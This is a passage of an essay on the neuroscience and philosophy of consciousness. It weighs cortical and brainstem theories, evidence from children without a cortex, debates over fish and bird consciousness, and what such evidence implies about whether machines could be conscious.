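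The theory explains why an animal would benefit from such a model, and why the model would, like experience, have a centre and a point of view, but not why it would feel like anything. The psychiatrist Ralf-Peter Behrendt made this objection in a commentary published with Merker's article. He accepted that the upper brainstem has final control over behaviour, but thought that its simulation becomes conscious only when the thalamus and cortex take part. He also pointed to dreams, in which people have vivid experiences while largely cut off from their senses, and doubted that activity in the colliculus matches what they dream about.

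Merker makes a testable prediction that what a person is conscious of never changes without activity in this midbrain system, even if the eyes stay still. In a 2006 brain-imaging study he cites, the colliculus was active when people experienced an illusion that combined sight and sound, and the stimuli were identical on trials when they did not experience it. But this is only a correlation, like the activity recorded in the thalamus.

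### What happens when the colliculus is removed

Key and colleagues think experiments on the colliculus refute Merker. Rodents and primates that have lost the colliculus have only modest problems with vision, but they should be blind if visual experience depended on it. Damage to the primary visual cortex, however, makes people blind, and damage to certain later visual areas takes away their experience of colour.

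Merker had already addressed the animal evidence in his article by comparing the brain to an army, which keeps functioning when it loses its commander. He wrote that a brain that loses its highest decision-making structure should likewise still choose targets, but less well. Macaques with a damaged colliculus fit this description. They still move their eyes to targets, but they make a smaller variety of movements and are hard to distract.

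This reply works for the control of behaviour, but not for consciousness. Merker also proposes that signals from the cortex enter awareness mainly by crossing a threshold in the colliculus. If so, removing the colliculus should greatly reduce what the animal experiences, even if it can still act. Merker could say that other parts of the system take over, since his theory also includes the zona incerta and the periaqueductal grey, but that would make the theory much harder to test. Key and colleagues' case is also weaker than they suggest, because they infer from the animals' behaviour that their visual experience has survived, but reject the same kind of inference when subcorticalists make it about children.

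### Solms's theory of feeling

Solms (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, gives the upper brainstem a similar role but starts with feelings, which he regards as conscious by nature. He therefore thinks that explaining what feelings do would also explain why there is experience, and that explaining vision or memory cannot do this.

He thinks that feelings grew out of homeostasis, the process that keeps the body's temperature, water and other conditions within safe limits. Homeostasis alone is not enough for consciousness, since a thermostat regulates temperature without feeling anything and the body regulates blood pressure without the person noticing. Feeling becomes useful when automatic adjustments fail and the animal has to act in a situation that its instincts did not prepare it for. The need that takes priority over the others becomes a feeling,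 such as hunger or thirst, and the animal can use that feeling to judge whether its choices are making things better or worse.

Solms expresses this in terms of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle. According to this principle, a living thing survives by predicting what its senses will register and by acting to keep its body in the few states compatible with life. Free energy is a mathematical quantity that falls as the animal's model of the world gets better at predicting its sensations. Solms proposes that the animal feels rising uncertainty about a need as unpleasant and falling uncertainty as pleasant. He places the final evaluation of needs mainly in the periaqueductal grey, which influences the rest of the brain through the arousal systems.

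Most neuroscientists think that the arousal systems of the upper brainstem set the level of consciousness and that the cortex supplies its contents. Solms replies that children without a cortex appear pleased or upset, not merely awake, which suggests that arousal has a content of its own. Solms and Panksepp had earlier argued that all consciousness ultimately comes from the upper brainstem.

Solms claims that the evidence amounts to a double dissociation, which researchers regard as the best way to separate two functions. In a double dissociation, one injury abolishes the first function and spares the second, and another injury does the reverse. The evidence he gives is only a single dissociation, because loss of the cortex supposedly spares a simple kind of consciousness, but damage to the brainstem abolishes every kind. That would show that cortical consciousness depends on the brainstem,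 which corticalists accept, but they dispute that a simple kind survives without a cortex.

Solms also concedes that evolution could conceivably have produced an unconscious mechanism that did the same job. He answers that animals could also move without legs, but this is no reason to doubt that they have legs. However, anyone can see an animal's legs, while nobody can independently check that the brainstem mechanism is felt, so the comparison does not help establish whether a child who cannot report experiences has them.

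### Surviving cortex and early rewiring

A corticalist can explain the children's behaviour without accepting either theory, for example by attributing it to their remaining cortex. Aleman and Merker reply that the children should then see better than they hear, because part of the visual cortex often survives in hydranencephaly but the auditory cortex almost never does. Carers report the opposite. The condition of the lower parts of the brain explains this pattern better, because the hearing pathways in the brainstem are intact, whereas the optic nerve often loses part of its blood supply.

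This is strong evidence that the children can respond to sounds without an auditory cortex, but not that the rest of their surviving cortex does nothing. A strip of frontal cortex might still respond to sounds that the brainstem has processed, and pleasure at a familiar voice might depend on that strip. Poor vision is also weak evidence that the visual cortex has failed, since a child with a damaged optic nerve would see poorly even with a healthy visual cortex. The girl with no visible cortex is better evidence, but she is only one case.

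The other possibility is early rewiring. Because the damage happens before birth, the surviving structures may have taken over functions that normally belong to the cortex. If so, the children's behaviour would show what an unusually developed brainstem can do, not an ordinary one. Merker thinks this explanation is unnecessary because animals that lose their cortex as adults also behave in organised ways. Coppola agrees that rats and cats operated on as adults resemble those operated on as newborns, although the early operation leads to better maternal behaviour and some other advantages. Animals operated on as adults still appear angry, afraid or curious, but most of their expressions of joy disappear.

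The animal evidence makes it unlikely that early rewiring explains everything. But no one has described a person who lost the whole cortex in adulthood, kept a healthy brainstem and still seemed to have feelings. Patients in a coma after widespread destruction of the cortex do not settle the matter either. Coppola notes that the cause is usually something like a poison or a metabolic failure, which also harms deeper structures.

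### Behaviour that looks like feeling

Even if the brainstem produced all of the children's behaviour, it might do so without any experience. Behrendt also makes this objection, and regards the smiles and cries as automatic patterns triggered by suitable events. Key and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physiologist Eduard Pflüger, who saw headless frogs move restlessly and draw in a leg after he pulled it, and inferred that they felt discomfort. Few people today would agree that a frog's spinal cord feels discomfort, so a response that looks emotional is not enough to establish a feeling.

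Smiling and laughing are particularly weak evidence of conscious experience. In 1926 the neurologist Eduard Gamper described a girl who smiled in the normal human way. An examination after her death found no brain tissue above the thalamus, and her thalamus had not worked. Merker takes this to show that the human brainstem has specifically human abilities. The case also shows that the brainstem can produce the movements of a smile by itself. People with hypothalamic hamartomas often laugh without being amused.

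Subcorticalists can make a better reply by pointing to flexible behaviour. A child who smiles at one tune and not another, or learns to press a switch for a favourite toy, is doing more than a headless frog, and so is a rat that learns to avoid a place where it received a shock. Unconscious learning could explain some of this, but the more varied and appropriate the behaviour is, the less it looks like a fixed reflex.

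But the survey found little of this flexibility in the children. Merker and Solms both hold that consciousness exists to help animals choose what to do, yet most carers said that their child could not make choices, use switches purposefully or reach for things. Aleman and Merker suggest that severe motor disability hides the children's abilities. They may be right, but the children still provide good evidence of emotional reactions and much weaker evidence of the decision-making that both theories are about. Rats provide better evidence of decision-making, but researchers have less reason to assume that a rat's brainstem works like a person's.

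### Lapses in awareness

Merker thinks the absence seizures some of the children have are further evidence that the children are conscious. One parent described a child during such a lapse as "off talking with the angels". In the survey, 60% of 101 carers reported such lapses, and 87% of those asked said it was easy to tell when the child was "back", for instance because the child blinked, looked around or started laughing.

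Aleman and Merker argue that the child is awake throughout the lapse, so what returns when it ends must be consciousness. The lapses show that the child has a responsive state and an unresponsive one, but not that the responsive state is felt. A seizure could also interrupt an unconscious system and then let it restart, and a parent would see the same stare and recovery.

It is also unclear what the lapses are. The carers identified them by sight, and nobody has systematically recorded the children's brain activity during them. Ordinary absence seizures seem to begin in the cortex, so if the lapses are of this kind, some of the children may have more working cortex than Merker supposes. The lapses could also be another kind of seizure that begins in deeper structures, since researchers have recorded seizures on the EEG of people with hydranencephaly who had no cortex at all. Recording an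 EEG during the lapses and comparing it with a scan of the remaining cortex would help distinguish these explanations, though it could not show whether the child feels anything between lapses.

### Coppola's conclusion

Coppola brings most of this evidence together in a 2025 review. He compares the cortex, the cerebellum and the older structures beneath the cortex, and asks which of them is enough for experience. He thinks the evidence from brain damage and stimulation points to the older structures. He treats hydranencephaly and animal surgery as the best evidence on whether those structures can produce experience without the cortex or merely support it. He tentatively concludes that they are enough for a basic form of experience.

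In *What gives rise to human consciousness?*, Coppola states the conclusion for general readers and adds that consciousness may be more common than people have realised. Coppola is more careful in the review, claiming in the abstract only that the body, the environment and these older structures are sufficient for behaviour that suggests basic experience. Coppola repeatedly acknowledges that the animals and children might behave this way without experiencing anything.

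The more careful version is well supported, at least for rats and cats. Coppola infers experience from behaviour because experience is the simplest explanation and because doctors already use behaviour to judge whether a patient is conscious. Behrendt also appeals to simplicity and reaches the opposite conclusion, so that argument does not settle much. The comparison with patients is more persuasive, because it would be inconsistent to count a smile or a preference as a sign of awareness in one patient and ignore it in another. But doctors learned to trust these signs in people with a cortex, some of whom recovered and could describe what they had experienced, whereas no child without a cortex has been able to confirm that the signs mean the same thing.

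Better studies of the children could still narrow the disagreement. Aleman and Merker note that nobody has observed a group of them systematically over several years. Researchers could scan each child, record which remnants of cortex respond to sounds or touch, and test for learned preferences using movements the child can make reliably. If children with no responsive cortex learned to choose what they liked, and changed their choices when their needs changed, the comparison with a headless frog would be much weaker.

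## What the evidence means for claims about physical substrates

Evidence from children without a cortex can help to show which parts of the human brain feeling requires. It does not follow that anything else with feelings must have those parts, or even be alive. Claims of that kind are about a mind's substrate, the physical material and structure in which it exists. They usually take this form:

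1. Consciousness requires a feature X.
2. Only substrate S has X.
3. Therefore only S can be conscious.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Brain research bears mainly on premise 1. For instance, a small stroke that causes coma is evidence about what human consciousness depends on. Evidence for premise 2, that nothing else could have X, has to come from other animals, engineering or physics. Even if neuroscientists identified X in people beyond doubt, they might still not know whether a silicon chip could have it.

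Most brain research also cannot establish Premise 1, because the premise is about consciousness in general and the research is mainly about people. Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, compare consciousness with addition. A person needs working neurons to add two numbers, but a calculator does not. Similarly, finding that people need some biological feature to be conscious would not show that everything does.

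### Four candidates for the required feature

| Candidate for X | Example | What would lack it |
|---|---|---|
| A brain region | The neocortex, or the upper brainstem | Birds and fish lack a neocortex, and machines lack both |
| A pattern of organisation | Many parts that act on one another in both directions | A lookup table, and perhaps any conventional computer |
| Living tissue | Cells that keep themselves alive | Every existing computer |
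| A computation | Making information available to many systems at once | Anything that does not perform it, whatever its material |

Corticalists and subcorticalists disagree about which brain region consciousness requires, but each side chose its region because of what it does. Workspace theorists favour the cortex because its long connections can broadcast information. Merker favours the upper brainstem because he thinks it combines an animal's needs, surroundings and possible actions. If another structure did the same job, neither side would have an obvious reason to deny it experience. Michel reasons this way when he attributes experience to birds.

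A computation is a series of steps that many different devices can carry out, whereas organisation, as used in the table, is the way a system's physical parts act on one another. A computer can simulate thousands of neurons that all influence one another at once, even though its processor carries out only a few steps at a time. Supporters of integrated information theory therefore think that even a perfect simulation of a conscious brain on such a computer would have little or no experience. Someone who takes X to be a computation does not have this reason to doubt that the simulation would be conscious.

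Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, divide the options more finely, into five levels on which consciousness might depend: behaviour, computation, internal causal structure, the organism's regulation of itself, and its relation to its surroundings. They treat claims about substrate as limits on which materials can support a given level. In the argument above, premise 1 concerns the choice of level and premise 2 concerns the limit on materials.

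### Why Key thinks fish do not feel pain

A theory of consciousness may name both a structure and a function, and the two can give opposite answers about whether animals are conscious. Paul, Sher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a comparative science of emotion*, illustrate this with Descartes. He linked the unity of conscious experience to the pineal gland, a single small structure near the centre of the brain. Many animals have a pineal gland, but Descartes denied that they are conscious because he thought they lacked the unlimited capacity for language and reasoning that he attributed to the human soul.

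The modern dispute over fish raises the same difficulty. The neuroscientist Brian Key, who later co-wrote the criticism of Merker's theory, first argues in *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* (2014) that the behaviour people take for pain is poor evidence of it. People with a completely severed spinal cord still pull a leg away from harmful things they cannot feel. Rats with an irritant in one paw still lick it after surgeons disconnect the forebrain. Morphine reduces the licking in intact rats but not in these, so Key infers that the feeling of pain arises in the forebrain. Fish without a forebrain still escape electric shocks, and many learn to avoid them, though more slowly. Fish that have lost the tail fin keep swimming against a current, whereas Key would expect an animal in pain to protect the injury.

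Key then lists what he considers the essential features of the human cortex: separate sensory regions, maps of the body and the visual field, several layers, columns of cells that work together, and strong connections over short and long distances. He proposes that a vertebrate needs these features "or their functionally analogous counterparts" to feel pain. The fish pallium, the roof of the forebrain, has no layers and seems to process visual signals diffusely. The midbrain of some fish does have layers and column-like units, but Key thinks it lacks the long two-way pathways that would bind the information together.

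His warning about behaviour is reasonable, but he applies it unevenly. He regards a rat's ability to learn to avoid shocks as consistent with pain, and notes that rats without a working forebrain cannot learn this. But Kolb and Whishaw found that rats missing only the cortex do learn to avoid a source of shocks. If avoidance learning is a sign of pain in rats, their finding is some evidence that pain does not need a cortex.

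### Replies to Key

Key restated the argument in *Why fish do not feel pain* (2016), which drew more than 40 published responses. Many respondents objected that different structures can do the same job. In *No cortex, no cry* (2016), Dinets remarked that by Key's logic, crickets must be deaf because they have no human-like ears, and birds cannot eat solid food because they have no teeth.

Godfrey-Smith (2016), in *Pain in parallel*, made the point more carefully. He accepted Key's claims about mammals and considered animals much less like them. Hermit crabs will leave their shells to escape an electric shock, depending on the quality of the shell, the strength of the shock and whether they can smell a predator. When researchers crushed an octopus's arm, the animal groomed and guarded the wound, became quicker to flee and sometimes shed the arm. The last common ancestor of crabs, octopuses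 and mammals probably lived more than 600 million years ago and had a simple nervous system. Complex nervous systems then evolved separately in each line, so flexible care of an injury cannot require a mammal's brain.

Godfrey-Smith's examples show that different nervous systems can produce the kind of behaviour that pain might explain, so the absence of the mammalian system in fish does not settle whether they feel pain. The examples do not show that pain accompanies the behaviour, and Godfrey-Smith does not claim that crabs or octopuses feel it.

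Key replied in *Going beyond just-so stories* (2016) that his critics had simplified his view. He said that he considers the features he identified necessary but not sufficient for pain, and that he had never claimed only a human cortex could produce it. He also complained that critics treat the brainstem as a black box. He argued that someone who thinks a bat's wing serves the same function as feathers should explain how feathers produce flight and then look for the equivalent in the bat. Similarly, someone who thinks a fish's brainstem produces pain should identify the circuit responsible.

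This is a fair demand, but Key's own account does not fully meet it. Nobody has explained how layers and columns produce a feeling, so nobody knows which of the features he names matter or what would count as a counterpart. Key also allows counterparts, which changes the requirement from a brain region to a pattern of organisation. A fish's lack of a cortex is then only a reason to look for that pattern elsewhere in its brain. He may be right that fish do not have it, but further work on their circuits could show otherwise.

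Other replies questioned what human evidence can establish about the cortex. Shriver distinguishes two senses in which cortical regions might be necessary for pain. He accepts that they can play a direct part in it at a particular time, but he thinks studies of brain damage contradict the claim that pain is impossible without them. The patient who still felt pain after losing nearly all of the anterior cingulate cortex is a counterexample for that region, though not for the cortex as a whole.

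In *Fish lack the brains and the psychology for pain*, Derbyshire (2016) allows that circuits below the cortex might support raw, immediate pain in fish, and thinks the cortex is clearly necessary only for pain that the animal explicitly knows it has. Subcorticalists could accept this, because raw pain would already be a conscious experience in the broad sense. So Derbyshire and Merker may disagree less about fish than their titles suggest.

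Striedter (2016), in *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, suspects that scientists draw opposite conclusions from much the same data because they hold strong prior beliefs. Scientists with no wish to reach a particular answer would also draw opposite conclusions if they chose different brain features as the requirement for consciousness.

### Birds and the organisation of the pallium

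Birds are a better test than fish of whether consciousness requires a neocortex, because experimenters can train birds to give something close to a report. In the crow experiment that Nieder describes, each trial showed either nothing or a stimulus of varying intensity, followed after a short delay by a red or blue cue. If the cue was red, the crow moved its head to report a stimulus and kept still to report none. A blue cue reversed the two responses, so the crow could not prepare a movement before the cue appeared.

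The team recorded single neurons in the nidopallium caudolaterale, an area with connections and functions similar to those of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. While the stimulus was on the screen, the neurons mainly followed its intensity. During the delay, many of them instead followed the answer the crow would later give. These neurons became active for faint stimuli that the crow went on to report but not for identical ones it missed. They also became active when the crow reported a stimulus that was not there.

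Birds and mammals have evolved separately for about 320 million years. The crow's area develops from a different part of the embryonic pallium than the neocortex, and it has different cell types and no layers. Nieder concludes that consciousness does not require a mammalian cortex. Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, add that in pigeons the same area is one of a few hubs densely connected to one another and to more specialised areas, much as workspace theory requires. They suggest that this wiring may matter more for consciousness than layers.

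The argument is weakest in treating the crow's answer as a report of experience. According to *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, the crow decides whether a stimulus is present, and researchers have used similar tasks to study such decisions in other animals without claiming anything about experience. A person in the same experiment could also say whether they saw something or only guessed. The recordings are good evidence that the neurons encode the crow's judgement, but weaker evidence that they are related to what the crow experiences.

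Even if crows are conscious, their experience might still depend on layers. Newer imaging methods have revealed layers and columns in the sensory areas of the bird pallium. Recurrent processing theory locates experience in sensory areas, so a supporter could argue that a crow sees with cortex-like tissue. The sense of smell makes this reply less convincing. *Indicators and Criteria of Consciousness in Animals and Intelligent Machines* points out that mammals process smell without features that neuroscientists consider typical of the neocortex, including an input layer and a relay in the thalamus, yet people plainly experience smells.

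If crows are conscious, consciousness does not require a neocortex, so premise 1 cannot include that requirement. Consciousness could still require some kind of organisation that mammals and birds evolved separately. The crow evidence gives little support to Merker or Solms, because the pallium is part of the forebrain. It also doesn't test whether the organisation has to be alive, because crows and people are both alive.

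### The case for computational functionalism

Computational functionalism is the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, whatever performs them. Neuroscience's success in explaining perception, memory and movement as information processing supports this view, because consciousness would be a strange exception if computation explains everything else the brain does.

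A thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers supports a closely related principle, that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with devices that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did, so the person talks and acts as before. If experience depended on the cells' material, it would have to fade or vanish at some point while the person sincerely kept describing bright colours and sharp pains. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes the experience would survive. The argument is persuasive, but it relies on a judgement of plausibility, and nobody can do the experiment.

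Functionalists also have to answer the objection that what a system computes depends on an observer's interpretation. Hilary Putnam argued that almost any physical system can count as running almost any program if someone is free to choose which physical states stand for which steps. Ma and Kanai (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, cite a recent version in which one changing voltage could represent Beethoven's Fifth Symphony or a list of share prices. If consciousness depended on computation in this sense, whether a system was conscious would depend on who was interpreting it.

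Ma and Kanai concede that labels cannot produce consciousness, but they distinguish how a computation is interpreted from how it is implemented. An engineer decides that a certain voltage means "1", but that decision does not make a transistor switch. The transistor would also have behaved differently with a different input, and no choice of labels can create that fact. They therefore require that any computation relevant to consciousness stay the same when someone relabels its parts, and be reflected in how those parts respond to interventions.

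This answers the objection well, but it makes functionalism more demanding. A system that looks up every reply in an enormous table could match a person's answers without anything like a person's internal organisation, so matching outputs is not enough. Ma and Kanai present their conditions as necessary but not sufficient, so they defend the possibility that X is a computation without showing that it is. Their version also brings functionalism closer to the view that X is a pattern of physical organisation.

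### The case for biological naturalism

Biological naturalists hold that consciousness depends on properties of living systems and not on computation alone. John Searle, who gave the view its name, imagined a man in a room who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese. His answers are perfect, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following rules for symbols cannot by itself produce understanding. He thought that brains produce consciousness through their biological causal powers, and that simulating a brain would not create a mind, just as simulating a storm would not make anything wet.

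Anil Seth links consciousness to metabolism and to the way living things maintain themselves. The same program can run on different computers, but a brain has no clear boundary between software and hardware. A neuron's activity changes its structure, and the neuron also has to keep itself alive. Many experiences, such as hunger and breathlessness, concern the condition of a body that can die. A computer can display a low-battery warning, but it does not die when the battery runs out.

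The philosopher Ned Block raises a different possibility, that consciousness depends on mechanisms beneath the level of computation. Klatzmann and Doerig explain this kind of view with an AND gate, a device that gives an output only when both of its inputs are on. An engineer could build one from electrical circuits or water pipes. Both versions would perform the same operation, but on this view the physical difference between them might matter for consciousness.

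The best evidence for biological naturalism is that every system people agree is conscious is also alive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because everything that could play chess was also alive until people built chess computers, which don't need metabolism. A computer can show that it plays chess, though, and nobody knows what a machine would have to do to show that it is conscious.

Solms places feeling in the brainstem but does not think it requires cells. He regards feeling as a function, like memory, and thinks that scientists should describe functions by abstract laws, ideally mathematical ones. In his book *The Hidden Spring* (2021), he proposes trying to build an artificial system that feels. On his account, the system would need to have needs of its own and to act on its uncertainty about meeting them. Brainstem theories may still seem to favour biological naturalism, because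 the structures they emphasise regulate the body's needs. A biological naturalist could also argue that an engineer can program a machine to pursue a goal but cannot give it anything at stake. Evidence about the brainstem cannot settle this disagreement, because a real brainstem both performs the function and is made of cells.

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru take a position between the two. They accept that consciousness may depend on computation, but argue that the brain computes in a way that present digital computers do not. In the brain, separate events such as the firing of a neuron occur within continuously changing electrical and chemical activity, processes at different scales depend on one another, and the need to save energy shapes how the whole system works. If they are right, running a larger program on a conventional chip would not be enough to produce consciousness, but an artificial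 device built on different principles might produce it.

### Biology in itself and biology for what it does

Klatzmann and Doerig ask which forms of biological naturalism scientists could test. On what they call the Type A view, biology matters in itself, so a machine could process information exactly as a brain does and still lack consciousness because of its material. On the Type B view, biology matters because it allows a kind of information processing that nothing else can.

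They argue that no experiment could support Type A. If surgeons replaced a crucial part of a patient's brain with a chip that processed information in the same way, the patient would, by assumption, behave as before, give the same reports and get the same result on every test. A supporter of Type A may say that the patient's experience has changed or gone, but no observation could confirm this. Visual implants already raise the problem on a small scale. Researchers have put electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who then reported simple visual experiences. Type A allows that the patient may have reported these experiences without having them.

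The argument shows that Type A is untestable, though Klatzmann and Doerig accept that it could still be true. The argument also affects functionalism more than they acknowledge. Functionalists predict that the patient with the chip is still conscious, but their evidence is the same set of reports. If those reports cannot show that experience has gone, they cannot show that it remains either. Functionalism may be the simpler theory, but the experiment would not favour it over Type A.

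Type B is easier to test, but its supporters must show both that a feature is unique to living things and that it matters for consciousness. Klatzmann and Doerig think current proposals show only one or the other. For example, experiments have linked consciousness to the way single neurons combine signals in their branches, but nobody has shown that an artificial device could not combine signals in the same way.

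Continuous change is another example. A neuron's voltage can take any value, whereas a digital computer rounds every number. In a chaotic system, a tiny rounding error can grow until the simulation's state is completely different from the original's. Weather is chaotic, but digital models still capture how hurricanes form, grow and move. A biological naturalist therefore has to explain what a rounded simulation of a brain would leave out, and why consciousness depends on it.

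Type B is compatible with a form of functionalism. If consciousness requires a certain kind of processing that only living things can carry out, functionalists are right about premise 1 and biological naturalists about premise 2. Both views could also be false.

### What each answer about the brain would change

Suppose that scientists had settled the dispute between corticalists and subcorticalists. A likelihood ratio can show how far the answer would help to decide between two views about substrates. On the living-tissue view, consciousness requires living tissue. On the organisation view, the right organisation is enough in any material. For any result,

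odds after the result = odds before it × P(result if living tissue is required) / P(result if organisation is enough).

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. A value of 1 means that the result was equally probable under both views, so it does not favor either.

The living-tissue view might fit slightly better with the brainstem being enough for consciousness, because the brainstem regulates the body. The organisation view might fit slightly better with the cortex being required, because the cortex has elaborate two-way connections. The probabilities in the table are invented to reflect these possible differences, and the last column assumes that each view started with a 50% chance.

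| Result | Probability if living tissue is required | Probability if organisation is enough | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the living-tissue view afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experience requires a cortex | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 46% |
| The brainstem is sufficient for some experience | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.33 | 57% |

Knowing exactly which brain structures consciousness requires would shift this person's estimate by less than ten percentage points either way, and slightly different guesses would reverse the direction. The effect is small because all the evidence comes from living neural tissue. Strokes, seizures, electrodes and surgery change which tissue is present and how it is working, so they can help show what a living brain needs for consciousness. They cannot show whether an artificial system with the same organisation would be conscious, because none of them compares such a system with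 living tissue.

Brain research rules out one simple version of the living-tissue view, that living neural tissue is enough by itself for conscious experience. A person under deep anaesthesia has a living brain and apparently no experience, so something about the tissue's activity or organisation must also matter. But this does not show that the activity or organisation would be enough without the tissue.

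The one view that might avoid this conclusion relies on a different meaning of "experience". In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) propose that experience is fundamental to reality and that self-maintaining life is the necessary physical sign of a subject. They think that going through the process of living is itself a basic kind of experience, present even in dreamless sleep. Evidence from anaesthesia cannot count against this, because the state they describe does not have to feel like anything in the ordinary sense.

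### Experience without brain activity

A proven case of rich experience with no brain activity at all would be difficult for several theories of consciousness to explain. The tissue might still be alive for a few minutes, but it would not be doing anything that biological naturalists think produces consciousness. Functionalists would have no computation to account for the experience. Even integrated information theory, which allows for experience in a quiet cortex, could not easily explain how neurons that had run out of energy could support the experience of a detailed scene.

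The result would therefore do little to separate the living-tissue view from the organisation view, but it would count heavily against both. Suppose that someone gives a 1% chance to the idea that experience can occur without brain activity, and divides the other 99% between the two physical views. If such a case has a probability of 0.2 on the first idea and 0.001 on each of the others, the chance of the first idea rises from 1% to

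(0.01 × 0.2) / (0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 67%.

These numbers are also invented, and the calculation applies only if the experience occurred while the brain was inactive. No near-death report has established that it did. We would expect reports like the existing ones if the experiences happen before the brain stops or while it recovers, so their likelihood ratio is much closer to 1.

Such a case would not show whether machines can be conscious. If the brain normally receives or filters a consciousness that exists apart from it, as van Lommel and Greyson suggest, an engineer might be able to build another receiver. Someone who thinks only living things can receive consciousness would need to argue for that, which would bring them back to premise 2.

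### Behaviour in children and in machines

Some subcorticalists infer feelings from the smiles and cries of children without a cortex. Machines can now produce behaviour that people find at least as expressive, and the ethicist John Danaher thinks this should count as evidence too. *Could a robot feel pain?* (Sharkey, 2024) describes his argument that if a robot behaves in the same way as an animal with recognised moral status, people should assume that the robot has that status as well.

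Marginal Revolution's *What Did We Learn From Torturing Babies?* (2025) supports a similar conclusion. It urges people not to repeat with animals and AI the mistake of doctors who once denied that newborn babies could feel pain. Segner (2016) applies the lesson to fish in *Why babies do not feel pain*. The doctors' denial relied partly on anatomy, since a newborn's brain is immature and many of its nerve fibres lack their insulating sheath. Later research concluded that babies can feel pain from at least about the 35th to 37th week of pregnancy.

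The history of denying that babies feel pain is a good reason to distrust confident arguments from anatomy. But babies have a cortex and grow into people who can describe their pain, so that mistake does not show that a fish or a machine can suffer. Marginal Revolution also says that a suffering being should not have to prove its pain, which assumes that the being suffers.

A cry is evidence of pain to the extent that it is more likely from someone in pain than from someone who feels nothing. For a child without a cortex, this likelihood ratio is probably modest, because the brainstem may be able to produce a cry automatically. For most of a chatbot's statements about feelings, the ratio is close to 1, because developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, so a chatbot could describe pain fluently whether or not it felt any. Its denials are equally uninformative if developers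 have trained it to say that it has no feelings.

This difference comes from how the behaviour arose, not from what the machine is made of. A robot that had never learned from human descriptions of pain, but began to guard a damaged limb and weigh further damage against other goals, would provide better evidence of feeling than a chatbot that pleads for its life. The same behaviour in a child would be stronger evidence still. The child has a brainstem like that of people who can report their feelings, and shares their evolutionary history and early development, so there was more reason to expect feelings before anyone saw the behaviour.

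Bekkers and Ciaunica imagine having to unplug either an AI that begs for its existence or a silent premature baby. They would save the baby because they believe only living things are subjects of experience. A functionalist could make the same choice for a more ordinary reason: the baby closely resembles beings known to be conscious, while the AI's words are poor evidence that it is conscious.

Key, by contrast, notes that robotic fish and computer models of the brain can perform complex tasks, and argues that if these models are not conscious, complex behaviour does not require awareness. His conclusion follows, but someone who accepts behaviour as evidence of consciousness in fish may not accept that the models lack it. Scientists who want to treat fish, children and machines differently need a reason that does not already assume which of them are conscious.

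How much weight to give a machine's behaviour depends on the choice of X. Someone certain that only living tissue can be conscious will not change their mind whatever a machine does. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth and the Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, combined different degrees of confidence in the five levels with different readings of the evidence about current language models, the systems behind chatbots. The resulting probabilities of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. They warn that this range illustrates the effect of the assumptions and is not an estimate of how likely these systems are to be conscious.
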